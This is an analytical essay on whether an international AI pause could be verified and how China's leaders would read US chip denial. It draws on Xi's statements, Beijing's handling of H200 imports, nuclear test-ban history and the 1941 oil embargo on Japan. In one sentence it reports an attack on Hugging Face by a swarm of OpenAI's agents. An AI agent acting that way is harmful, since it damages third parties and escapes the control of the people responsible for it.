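In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States would mostly obey an AI arms control treaty because its legal system would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China didn't. They compare the violations they expect from China with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control agreements. They also think China likes the idea of AI arms control because it is behind and would benefit if everyone else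 slowed down. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, machines, software and cloud access.

They consider verification close to impossible because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign, leaving inspectors nothing to count. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of their paper that makes this point. The objection is a good one against a treaty on how people use finished models, but it applies less to the draft by Scher and colleagues, which mainly limits training. Training takes large numbers of chips, which inspectors can count.

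Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on knowing where the chips are. They cite two pieces of evidence that current controls leak: a fraud case in Singapore over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Inspectors inside Chinese data centers would make such leaks easier to find.

Their argument about the consequences of failure is stronger. China gets some extra chips if it evades unilateral denial, but evading a treaty would let it get ahead while American companies stand still.

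### Could inspectors verify a deal?

The monitoring that Plan A requires can't yet be done well. Alexander says the technology would take one to two years to develop. Friedman is more skeptical in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, pointing out that the plan has to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, although its own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or not on track.

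Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring devices built into chips to take another two to five years. Until then, they would rely on people and simple hardware, such as inspectors stationed at data centers and cables between chips that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one. Owners would have to switch off any group of chips whose activity nobody could check.

Big data centers are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. Plan A's figure of 98.5% depends partly on sales records, which are least reliable for smuggled chips. If Nanos and colleagues are right about smuggling, China already has more restricted chips than the secret project has in Plan A's scenario. Many of those chips are presumably in buildings large enough to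 find, but I would not be confident of finding the last few percent.

 

Better algorithms make the problem harder every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations could match one of 10²⁴ today in a little over four years, and 16 H100s could finish it in a week. This is why their treaty restricts research as well as chips, even though research is much harder to inspect than a data center.

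For the same reason, Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on AI capabilities could last. They put more hope in joint safety research and in sharing safety methods, even with a rival. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

### Taiwan and the terms of a bargain

Friedman also complains that Plan A treats Taiwan as a side issue when it is central to the problem. Alexander does little to rebut this when he says the world's AI chip companies and factories are in the United States, China "or client states kept on very short leashes". Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would all have their own demands.

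Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan could accept chip inspections in the same way it accepts nuclear ones. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

That might solve the inspection problem, but it leaves open who controls Taiwan's fabs. Read literally, the draft sets a presumption against members selling chipmaking machines to anyone outside a member state. Taiwan would need an exemption, and if the exemption required the council's consent, Beijing would have a say in whether TSMC could expand. Taipei would probably want a great deal in return.

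Even with perfect inspections, the two big powers would have to agree on who gains. Friedman argues that the terms that would attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. He reports that Plan A puts the chance of its deal happening at 3% to 15%, depending on the author, and the chance that the deal would then collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years at about 48%. Together, those figures imply a roughly 2% to 8% chance that the deal happens and is still in good shape a decade later. Plan A recommends the deal anyway, on the grounds that the alternatives are worse.

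*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July's debate over the plan, adds that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company discovers a promising but risky training method, and the American president and Xi bargain, yell and make threats until Xi agrees to a ban. A co-author of the plan replied that muddling through like this would still be a significant improvement on the present.

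The same critic doubts that China would see a need for such an invasive deal. China may be eight months behind in AI, but it leads in batteries, drones, industrial robots and electricity, and its leaders may not believe that a short lag in one technology could ruin them. The Plan A author conceded that the case for China signing would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't see the danger of a small gap. But he added that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China did catch up.

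## How China's leaders describe chip controls

Chip denial is more likely to provoke serious retaliation if China's leaders see it as a hostile act, and they already describe it as one in public. Since 2023, Xi Jinping has mostly portrayed American technology controls as an attempt to stop China from developing, while his ministries also complain about unfair trade. But in the statements below, neither he nor the ministries tied the controls to the use of force. Beijing's handling of the chips it can legally buy also suggests less alarm than its language does.

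### Xi's statements in 2023 and 2024

Xi made his bluntest remark on March 6, 2023, five months after the first broad chip controls, when he told political advisers from China's business associations that Western countries led by the United States were engaged in all-round "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Wong, Zhai and Areddy (2023), in *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech*, noted that Xi had generally avoided criticizing the United States directly in public.

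In 2023, Xi Jinping listed Western pressure, alongside the pandemic and a weakening economy, as a reason why the previous five years had been hard, and then asked private companies to do more for technological self-reliance. He did not mention chips, but he presumably had chip controls in mind, along with tariffs, sanctions and American alliances in Asia. The Chinese text is on the state broadcaster's website, as 央视网's *习近平在看望参加政协会议的民建工商联界委员时强调 正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展* (2023).

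The Associated Press (2023) reported that two days later Xi called for China to bring its armed forces up to world-class standards more quickly. The timing is weak evidence that he saw technology controls as a military matter, because both speeches took place during the annual session of China's parliament, when Xi addresses one group of delegates after another.

Xi was more specific when he met President Biden near San Francisco that November. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), he complained about export controls, investment screening and sanctions. He said that stifling China's technological progress was "nothing but a move to contain" its development and deprive its people of their right to it. He asked Biden to lift the sanctions and give Chinese companies fair treatment.

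Xi raised Taiwan separately and called it the most sensitive issue between the two countries. According to a US official quoted by the South Korean news site asiae.co.kr, he denied having a plan for military action but explained the conditions under which China might use force. So he was willing to discuss force at that meeting, and did so when talking about Taiwan.

In March 2024, Xi met Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, whose government had started requiring licenses for exports of some chipmaking machines. Xi told him that technological barriers would only lead to "division and confrontation" and that nobody could stop China's scientific progress, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2024). CCTV, another state broadcaster, did not mention the machines in its online report of the meeting, according to VOA (2024).

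Xi came closest to a threat in a phone call with Biden on April 2, 2024, when he said that if the United States was determined to contain China's high-tech development, China was not going to "sit back and watch". A reporter asked the next day what that meant. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on April 3, 2024* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang answers by reading out a long summary of the call and promising to safeguard China's rights, but he names no measure. Xi had used similar words about Taiwan in the same call, saying that China would not "sit on its hands" over separatism and foreign support for it, but he described only Taiwan as the "first red line".

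In Lima in November 2024, Xi Jinping gave Biden a list of four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and China's "development right". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) gives no specific consequence for crossing any of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking China's "Four Red Lines" and Its Warning to Trump* interprets the fourth as mainly a demand to reverse export controls and tariffs, and chip controls are probably the biggest concern.

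Washington tightened the chip controls again about two weeks after Lima, and China responded by banning exports of several minerals to the United States. This retaliation was economic, and it is probably the best evidence so far of what the fourth red line means in practice.

### The reaction of November 17, 2026

The Chinese government responded within a day to the new US rule on renting chips in foreign data centers. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to control dealings between other countries. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), he also accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries and promised to take necessary steps, without saying what they were.

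Guo used the word "coercion", but he described something closer to economic warfare than to coercive denial, because he mentioned no demand that China could meet.

The Commerce Ministry's statement was more conditional. Its spokesperson threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", but also hoped the two countries could return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The statement came the day before Trump was due in Shenzhen. Neither ministry mentioned Taiwan or military force.

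| Date | Speaker | Main complaint | Threatened response |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Xi, to Chinese political advisers | Containing China (chips not named) | None |
| November 2023 | Xi, to Biden | Stopping China's development; unfair treatment of its companies | None |
| March 2024 | Xi, to Rutte | Blocking technology and breaking supply chains | None |
| April 2024 | Xi, to Biden | Stopping China's development | China won't "sit back and watch" |
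| November 2024 | Xi, to Biden | Stopping China's development | None named, but a "red line" |
| November 17, 2026 | Foreign Ministry | Unfair trade; suppressing high-tech industry | "Necessary" steps |
| November 17, 2026 | Commerce Ministry | Unfair trade | Countermeasures if the US persists |

Xi's complaint that the controls violate China's right to develop is harder to settle than the Commerce Ministry's complaint about unfair trade. Washington could address the ministry's complaint by issuing more licenses or exempting some companies, but the obvious remedy for Xi's is to end the controls.

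None of these speakers says that chip controls put China in military danger. When they mention security, they usually accuse Washington of using it as a pretext. The Commerce Ministry promised to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", but Xi used the same phrase in Lima to describe his general policy toward the United States, so it is not necessarily a military warning.

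### Why the words are weak evidence of intent

Much of this language is routine. Guo complained that the United States overstretches the concept of national security, and Xi made the same complaint in Lima two years earlier. The Commerce Ministry hoped that Washington would work with China "in the same direction", and Wang expressed the same hope at a press conference in April 2024 when discussing a visit by the US Treasury secretary. Officials use these phrases for both large and small disputes, so it is hard to tell from them how seriously Beijing takes a particular rule.

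Some of this language is also meant for people at home. An English version of Xi's March 2023 speech, published alongside the Chinese text, left out his accusation against the United States but kept the comments on either side of it, about how remarkable the past five years had been and how fast the economy had grown. Xi's audience had just been through a year of 3% growth, and he wanted them to invest with confidence. Blaming foreigners for part of the trouble would have helped with that.

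China's leaders also use strong language to bargain. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that Beijing knew Trump would probably cross its red lines. Announcing them in advance would still let China blame him for the resulting tension and say it had no choice but to retaliate.

Such statements are weak evidence that China's leaders see chip controls as a threat to the Communist Party's survival, because leaders who didn't see them that way would probably say similar things. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that the leaders see such a threat. If leaders who see it would make these statements 95% of the time, and leaders who don't would make them 85% of the time, hearing the statements raises the 20% only to about 22%. The two likelihoods would have to be much further apart for the statements to matter a lot.

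The lack of any threat of force over chip controls is somewhat reassuring, because Beijing talks openly about using force over Taiwan, where it wants to deter people. It is not conclusive, since a government planning an attack might keep quiet about it.

### What Beijing has done

Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence than statements. After Washington agreed to license H200 sales in January 2026, Beijing itself held up most of the imports.

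In July, Chinese officials told leading AI companies that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200 chips. Companies had to say how many they wanted and why, and the total might be fewer than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts cited by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of computing power for training while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. If all ten had similar allowances, the US would permit sales of up to a million chips, about five times Beijing's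 reported ceiling.

Sources told Reuters that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). That is nearly a third of the computing power of an AI lab the size of OpenAI, by the Institute for Progress's yardstick. Chinese companies wanted the chips. The unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, or over $800,000.

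If Beijing agreed with Amodei that the next few years would decide who led the world, it would probably have let those chips in. It seems to care more about not depending on the United States than about getting as much computing power as possible right away. This makes it less likely that China's leaders currently see a chip shortage as an emergency.

However, Chinese companies were also renting chips abroad and getting smuggled ones, so turning away H200s hurt them less than it appears from the numbers. A government that expected the United States to cut it off eventually would also want to avoid relying on American chips. Refusing the H200s is therefore consistent with a belief that Washington is hostile, though it suggests Beijing is preparing for a long contest rather than an imminent crisis.

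Xi's diplomacy in November was also calmer than his ministries' statements. He met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which China Money Network describes as a break with nearly five decades of precedent. Xi said they should manage disagreements they couldn't resolve immediately to keep conflicts from escalating. The official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention chips. In it, Xi asks both sides to address each other's concerns on trade and separately warns about Taiwan.

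Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing blamed the latest controls on divisions within the Trump administration. If she is right, Beijing has a reason to bargain, since a friendly president might overrule the US officials who want tighter controls. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called one Xi–Trump meeting the friendliest of the year but did not expect it to change Washington's decision to compete strategically with China.

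### A nuisance, a spur or a threat to survival

*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes Chinese industry analysts who treat the controls as a real constraint that China can work around. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, thought a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the switch to Chinese chips. Xiang Ligang, another telecom specialist, said the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last for quite some time, but that China might do as well or better at making AI cheap and widely available.

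Tao's article appeared in Global Times, a newspaper run by the Communist Party with an obvious interest in making China look resilient, so Xiang's admission about the gap is more credible than his optimism about the rest. The article also shows that a Chinese commentator can say in state media that China will stay behind at the frontier without treating this as a catastrophe.

Some outside analysts think the controls matter more to Beijing than this. OSW, a Polish research institute, ranks them second, after Taiwan, among China's fundamental grievances. It argues that infrastructure spending and exports can no longer drive China's growth as they used to, so the leadership is relying on innovative industries, and the controls could make that strategy fail. Garcia Herrero also thinks it is very important for China to prevent further controls.

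A long slump could weaken the party and even threaten its survival, because the party bases much of its claim to rule on having made people richer. The Council on Foreign Relations article quotes a government paper that calls subsistence and development the primary human rights. But chips are only one influence on growth, and Xi's list in Lima put development on a separate red line from China's path and system, which the same article connects to the security of the regime.

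China's leaders seem to view the present controls as a serious economic grievance and a reason to build their own chips. There is much less evidence that they view the controls as a threat to survival. Their view could change if they came to believe that advanced AI would decide the military balance.

### How they would probably describe a pause enforced by denial

Xi told Biden in 2023 that stifling China's technological progress was containment. A coalition that used chip denial to enforce a pause would be deliberately slowing China's progress in AI, so Xi could make the same accusation with more justification. Saying the purpose was safety probably wouldn't help much by itself, because Chinese officials already dismiss American security arguments as a pretext and Washington has spent four years using these controls to stay ahead.

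In Lima, Xi objected to a country depriving another of development "so as to maintain its leading status". That part of the complaint would be harder to repeat against a coalition that had stopped its own companies from extending its lead, although Beijing might not believe that it had.

Ending H200 sales would matter little to China's leaders, who have blocked most of those sales themselves. Losing the smuggled and rented chips as well would hurt far more, so Beijing would probably respond more strongly than its fairly calm conduct so far suggests.

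Xi said in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, which gives negotiators some common ground. But he was asking for the two countries to coordinate, not offering to accept U.S. limits.

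## Whether a coalition that also restrains itself is read differently

A coalition that slowed its own AI companies could tell Beijing that it accepted every limit it asked of China. This restraint would probably make chip denial look less hostile, but only if the coalition gave up something that a government set on dominating AI would refuse to give up. Most American proposals for slowing down are designed to avoid that sacrifice.

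### When restraint tells a rival something

*Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, explains how a state can judge whether its rival would rather cooperate or exploit it. Friendly words don't help, because both kinds of rival would say them. A concession helps if a trustworthy state would risk it and an untrustworthy one would lose too much by making it. In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks, so Western governments had good reason to think better of him.

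Charles Osgood, a psychologist, had proposed a more gradual approach in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A state announces a small concession, carries it out regardless of what the rival promises, makes it easy to check, and invites a similar step in return. If the rival responds, the next concession is bigger. The state keeps enough weapons to retaliate, so no single step puts it in danger. An untrustworthy state could also take the small early steps without much risk, so the rival learns little from them and more from larger ones.

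A coalition could follow Osgood by stopping large training runs for 60 days, letting Chinese inspectors verify the pause, and asking China to do the same. If the coalition tightened chip controls in the same week, Beijing would have to guess which move showed what the coalition really wanted.

### Three designs

A coalition could combine chip denial with any of three policies toward its own companies. Beijing could learn little about the coalition's motives from a policy that a coalition seeking lasting dominance in AI would choose as readily as one that mainly wants safety.

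**The coalition denies chips and keeps racing.** An ambitious coalition would do this. A safety-minded one might too, if it believed Amodei's argument that a country needs a lead before it has room to be careful. But Chinese leaders can't see the coalition's motive, and they could reasonably assume it is ambition.

If the coalition both denies chips and pauses, its behavior reveals more about its intentions than denial alone, but less than it may seem, because denial can offset the lead it loses by pausing. Suppose the coalition is six months ahead, measured in months of progress at full speed, and then works at half speed for a year, advancing by six months. If denial also halves China's speed, China advances by the same amount and the lead is still six months. If denial cuts China to a third of its speed, the lead grows to eight months, which an ambitious coalition would welcome.

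Even an ambitious coalition could halt completely. If China were moving at half speed, the coalition could stop for nine months and restart while still six weeks ahead. Only a halt that continued after China had caught up would clearly distinguish a safety-minded coalition from an ambitious one. But a safety-minded coalition that distrusted Chinese labs would probably also restart before then, so it could have no way to prove its sincerity.

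**The coalition pauses and offers China membership on equal terms.** As in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, China could buy chips again, and the coalition would deny them only to states that stayed outside. An ambitious coalition would dislike these terms because it would have to give up its lead, but it might still offer them if it expected China to refuse, since it would then give up nothing. Beijing would learn more about the coalition's intentions if the coalition acted before getting an answer, for instance by admitting Chinese inspectors to an American data center.

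The table puts invented numbers on this. Before seeing any policy, Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that the coalition is safety-minded.

| Policy | Chosen by a safety-minded coalition | Chosen by an ambitious coalition | Beijing's new estimate that the coalition is safety-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny chips and race | 20% | 75% | 10% |
| Deny chips and pause | 40% | 20% | 46% |
| Pause and offer equal membership | 40% | 5% | 77% |

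The middle row is the most sensitive to its assumptions. If the pause required so little sacrifice that 40% of ambitious coalitions would choose it, Beijing would learn nothing from it and its estimate would stay at 30%.

Even if Beijing became certain that the coalition wanted only safety, China would still be short of chips and permanently in second place, a position Goldstein and Salib expect it to reject.

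### Amodei's proposal and Beijing's answer

The closest thing to a test came on September 12, 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was alarmed by how much AI was speeding up its own development and by an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on the rate of progress agreed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The only firm commitment was that Anthropic would bring in the evaluators. He said pacing did not mean halting training.

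In the same essay, Amodei urged Washington to withhold AI chips and chipmaking machines from China, and to act against chip smugglers and the renting of chips abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He thought these measures could "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026). He also wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation.

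Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, asked about the essay two days later, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A Global Times editorial called the essay disguised containment, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

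Beijing's best-known supposed reply to the essay was probably a response to American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Stan reports that the Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". But Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows the ministry using that phrase in answer to those accusations on September 9, three days before the essay appeared. In the same statement, the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for distillation, and said China was willing to hold professional talks on AI as equals.

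The Chinese experts quoted in state media made several objections, and a real pause would answer some of them better than others.

In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), telecom analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." A coalition that visibly stopped its own companies would prove him wrong, and would surprise Chinese officials more if his cynicism is widespread among them.

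Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei admitted needing China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. A coalition could answer half of this objection by giving up the lead, but it would still be slowing China down for as long as it withheld chips. The News International paraphrased Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute as making a similar point, that Beijing sees an irony in Washington asking for collaboration while limiting the computing power that would make it possible.

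Other critics questioned Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that AI companies gain policy influence and higher valuations by making AI sound dangerous. American investors and journalists raised the same suspicion, so it doesn't depend on hostility between the United States and China. The suspicion would be less plausible if directed at a government that limited its own companies by law.

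All of this is weak evidence about how China would respond to a self-binding pause. Amodei runs a company, and no government had adopted his plan. He proposed no binding limit on American training, and he said pacing would work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Meanwhile, the American president was saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". By Kydd's standard, the essay contained almost nothing that an ambitious country would have refused to offer. Chinese leaders would have rejected it whether they were waiting for a real sacrifice or could not be reassured by anything.

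The reaction of Chinese commentators shows that talk of pacing doesn't soften chip denial. They noticed the combination immediately and treated the chip controls as the part that mattered.

In November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei still combined restraint with export controls, calling for legislation that would include speed limits on AI development and wanting Washington to maintain its controls. But he described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

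Leicht and Singer (2026) are more hopeful about Beijing in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* Singer thinks Beijing's rejection probably reflected geopolitics rather than a permanent position, and that Beijing may change its mind as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If so, the coalition's stated reason for pausing would become easier to believe without any new concession. Beijing also kept cooperation going on smaller matters. Later in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

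### Nuclear precedents

Governments have tried restraint of this kind with nuclear weapons. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear tests, and Washington dismissed the announcement as propaganda. The Soviet Union had just finished a large series of tests and the United States was about to start one, so even a Soviet government with no interest in peace would have had reason to make the same announcement.

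From November 1958, however, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing while they negotiated. The moratorium lasted nearly three years without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961 with a new series of tests that included the largest nuclear explosion in history. An unverified pause can last for a while, but the other side may use the time to prepare to end it.

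President Kennedy tried again in June 1963, with an approach that closely resembled Osgood's. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either, and within two months the three governments signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground.

China refused to join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and called it a fraud meant to preserve a nuclear monopoly. The treaty's sponsors accepted the same limits they asked of everyone, but they already had large arsenals and could keep improving them through underground tests, which the treaty allowed. China had not yet tested a bomb and was preparing to do so above ground. A cap on AI training could be unequal in the same way if the leading countries kept the powerful models they had already trained.

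China's suspicion was also partly correct. Kennedy had told his negotiator to find out whether the Soviets would help to limit or prevent China's nuclear program, and American officials studied attacks on Chinese nuclear sites. China denounced the treaty and continued its program, testing its first bomb in October 1964. The country with the lead, not the one trying to catch up, considered using force. It would be risky to expect the same pattern today, because China in 1963 could neither seriously hurt the United States nor expect to gain by attacking it.

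The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is openly unequal. It lets the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them and forbids all other members to build any. In return, the five promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and non-nuclear members have complained ever since that they have not done so. Yet nearly every country joined. India refused, calling the treaty discriminatory, and tested a device in 1974. China stayed out until 1992, when it joined as one of the five.

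The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that most countries will tolerate unequal limits on a technology they don't urgently want. The countries that refuse tend to be those that want it most, and China's interest in AI looks much more like India's interest in nuclear weapons than like a typical member's.

### Slowing down without China

The United States could also slow its own companies without asking anything of China or adding to the existing chip controls. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from summer 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote Plan A, describes several ways to do this. As a stopgap, Washington could make AI companies spend all their computing power on serving customers, which would leave none for training. A longer-lasting rule might reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that the companies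 would have to publish. Another option would let companies use AI to help build new AI only if the model they used was at least nine months old.

An American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced algorithms to copy or steal. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. China would then be making four to eight months of progress in twelve, which is one-third to two-thirds of the recent pace. This is a rough guess, and it presumably assumes current chip controls. Still, it would be a large effect for a policy that takes nothing from China and gives Beijing little to retaliate against.

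Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, replies that slowing down gives the lead away. He argues that a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan would hurt the United States in both. China is already ahead in open models, with Alibaba's Qwen downloaded three billion times in six months. House Speaker Mike Johnson likewise said that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium.

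Downloads measure popularity more than capability, so Leavy's evidence mostly concerns open models. His worry about the frontier is harder to dismiss. If Chinese labs depend less on American models than the AI Futures Project thinks, the United States might have closer to four months than twelve.

The project answers that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. It adds that American companies currently have poor protection against theft by governments, so if they race to build very powerful AI, China could steal it. Slowing down while improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead.

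These are good arguments to make in Washington, but they would weaken the signal to Beijing, because an ambitious country would also choose a pause that it could reverse at will and that might widen its lead. Chinese officials would also have trouble verifying the pause, since the auditors in the domestic plan would work for or with the American government. The AI Futures Project expects that the two countries would find it harder to agree on auditors than Washington would on its own.

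A domestic slowdown therefore does more to avoid provoking China than to reassure it. It is also temporary. In the project's view, it can gain a year or so at most, compared with years or even decades for an international agreement. After that, the United States would have to speed up, reach a deal with China, or find another way to slow China down, most obviously through stricter chip denial.

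## The 1941 oil embargo on Japan as a comparison

People who fear that stricter chip denial could lead to war usually point to Japan's response to the oil embargo of 1941. Japanese leaders had already accepted some risk of war, but the embargo gave them a deadline. Chip denial is less likely to give China a deadline, because chips keep working after the supply stops and China can make some of its own.

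### From the war in China to the asset freeze

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in July 1937. Its generals expected a quick victory but didn't get one. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), a study for the US Army War College, puts the army's losses in China at 180,000 dead by the time of Pearl Harbor. The fighting also made Japan more dependent on American oil and metal.

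Washington opposed the invasion but restricted trade only gradually.

- January 1940: The United States ends its 1911 commercial treaty with Japan, which leaves it free to limit exports.
- July 1940: Congress lets President Roosevelt restrict exports that the United States needs for its own defense. He stops sales of high-octane aviation fuel and some scrap metal.
- September 1940: Japan moves into northern French Indochina, now northern Vietnam, and allies itself with Germany and Italy. Roosevelt bans all exports of scrap iron.
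- December 1940 and January 1941: Washington adds iron ore, steel and copper. The United States had supplied 80% of Japan's copper.
- July 2, 1941: Japanese leaders, meeting in front of the emperor, decide to take bases in southern Indochina even if that means war with Britain and the United States.
- July 24: Roosevelt offers Japan equal access to Indochina's food and raw materials if the territory becomes neutral. Nothing comes of it, and Japanese troops move in the next day.
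- July 26: Roosevelt freezes Japan's assets in the United States. Britain and the Netherlands take similar steps.

The new bases put Japanese forces within reach of Singapore, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), which had the only other oil fields that could conveniently meet Japan's needs.

### How the freeze became an oil embargo

Roosevelt did not order a complete oil embargo, because he thought one would drive Japan to seize the Dutch East Indies. He meant to keep selling Japan smaller amounts and to use the freeze as a "noose around Japan's neck" that he could tighten now and then.

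Under the freeze, a Japanese buyer needed an export license for the oil and then permission to spend frozen dollars on it. A committee from the State, Treasury and Justice departments controlled the dollars. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), from the history blog Friar Musings, explains that some oil purchases had export licenses, but Japan could not pay for them without the committee's approval. Dean Acheson, who represented the State Department on the committee, wanted a full cut-off, and the committee never released the money.

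In August, Roosevelt was meeting Winston Churchill off Newfoundland while his secretary of state, Cordell Hull, was on vacation in West Virginia, according to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*. When Roosevelt learned that oil sales had stopped, he let the decision stand. The record suggests that he may have worried about appearing to retreat or concluded that war was coming anyway.

Historians still disagree about how deliberate the embargo was. 안 (2024), a Korean study, describes two standard accounts, both of which hold that Roosevelt wanted oil sales to continue. Irvine Anderson attributes the cutoff to bureaucratic confusion, and Jonathan Utley attributes it to Acheson acting on his own. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was purposeful and grew out of a policy dating from the years after the First World War, through which Washington had helped make Japan dependent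 on American oil.

In *Bankrupting the Enemy*, his 2007 book on the freeze, Edward Miller also holds Acheson responsible, but he mainly argues that the loss of money did more damage than the loss of any single product. According to a summary by the book's publisher, the U.S. Naval Institute, Roosevelt also barred Japan from selling gold to the US Treasury, the only open gold market left after 1939. Japan then had no dollars for oil or anything else. Miller reviewed 37 studies of Japan's resource shortages and found that no US agency had worked out what the freeze as a whole would do to the country. Record estimates that the freeze, together with the British and Dutch measures, destroyed between half and three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade.

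Japanese leaders had little reason to care which American official was responsible. The oil had stopped, and Roosevelt had not restarted it.

### How much oil Japan had

Published figures for Japan's dependence on American oil range from 50% to 80%, largely because they measure different things. According to Record, Japan imported 90% of its oil and bought 75% to 80% of those imports from the United States. American oil was therefore 68% to 72% of Japan's total supply. Record says elsewhere that the embargo cut off 80% of Japan's requirements, but he seems to be using the share of imports. Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) gives 50% from the United States and 25% from the Dutch East Indies, but its figures cover only crude oil and describe the 1930s as a whole. These differences mattered little once Britain and the Netherlands joined the embargo, because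 Japan then lost nearly all its oil imports.

Officials in Tokyo also disagreed about how long the stockpile would last.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Admiral Nagano, navy chief of staff, summer 1941 | 18 months for the fleet at war |
| Teiichi Suzuki, head of the Planning Board, September 1941 | Empty by June or July 1942, even with strict civilian rationing |
| Hideki Tojo, prime minister, November 1941 | No oil for military use in two years |
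| Record | 18 to 24 months at normal use, and much less in a major campaign |

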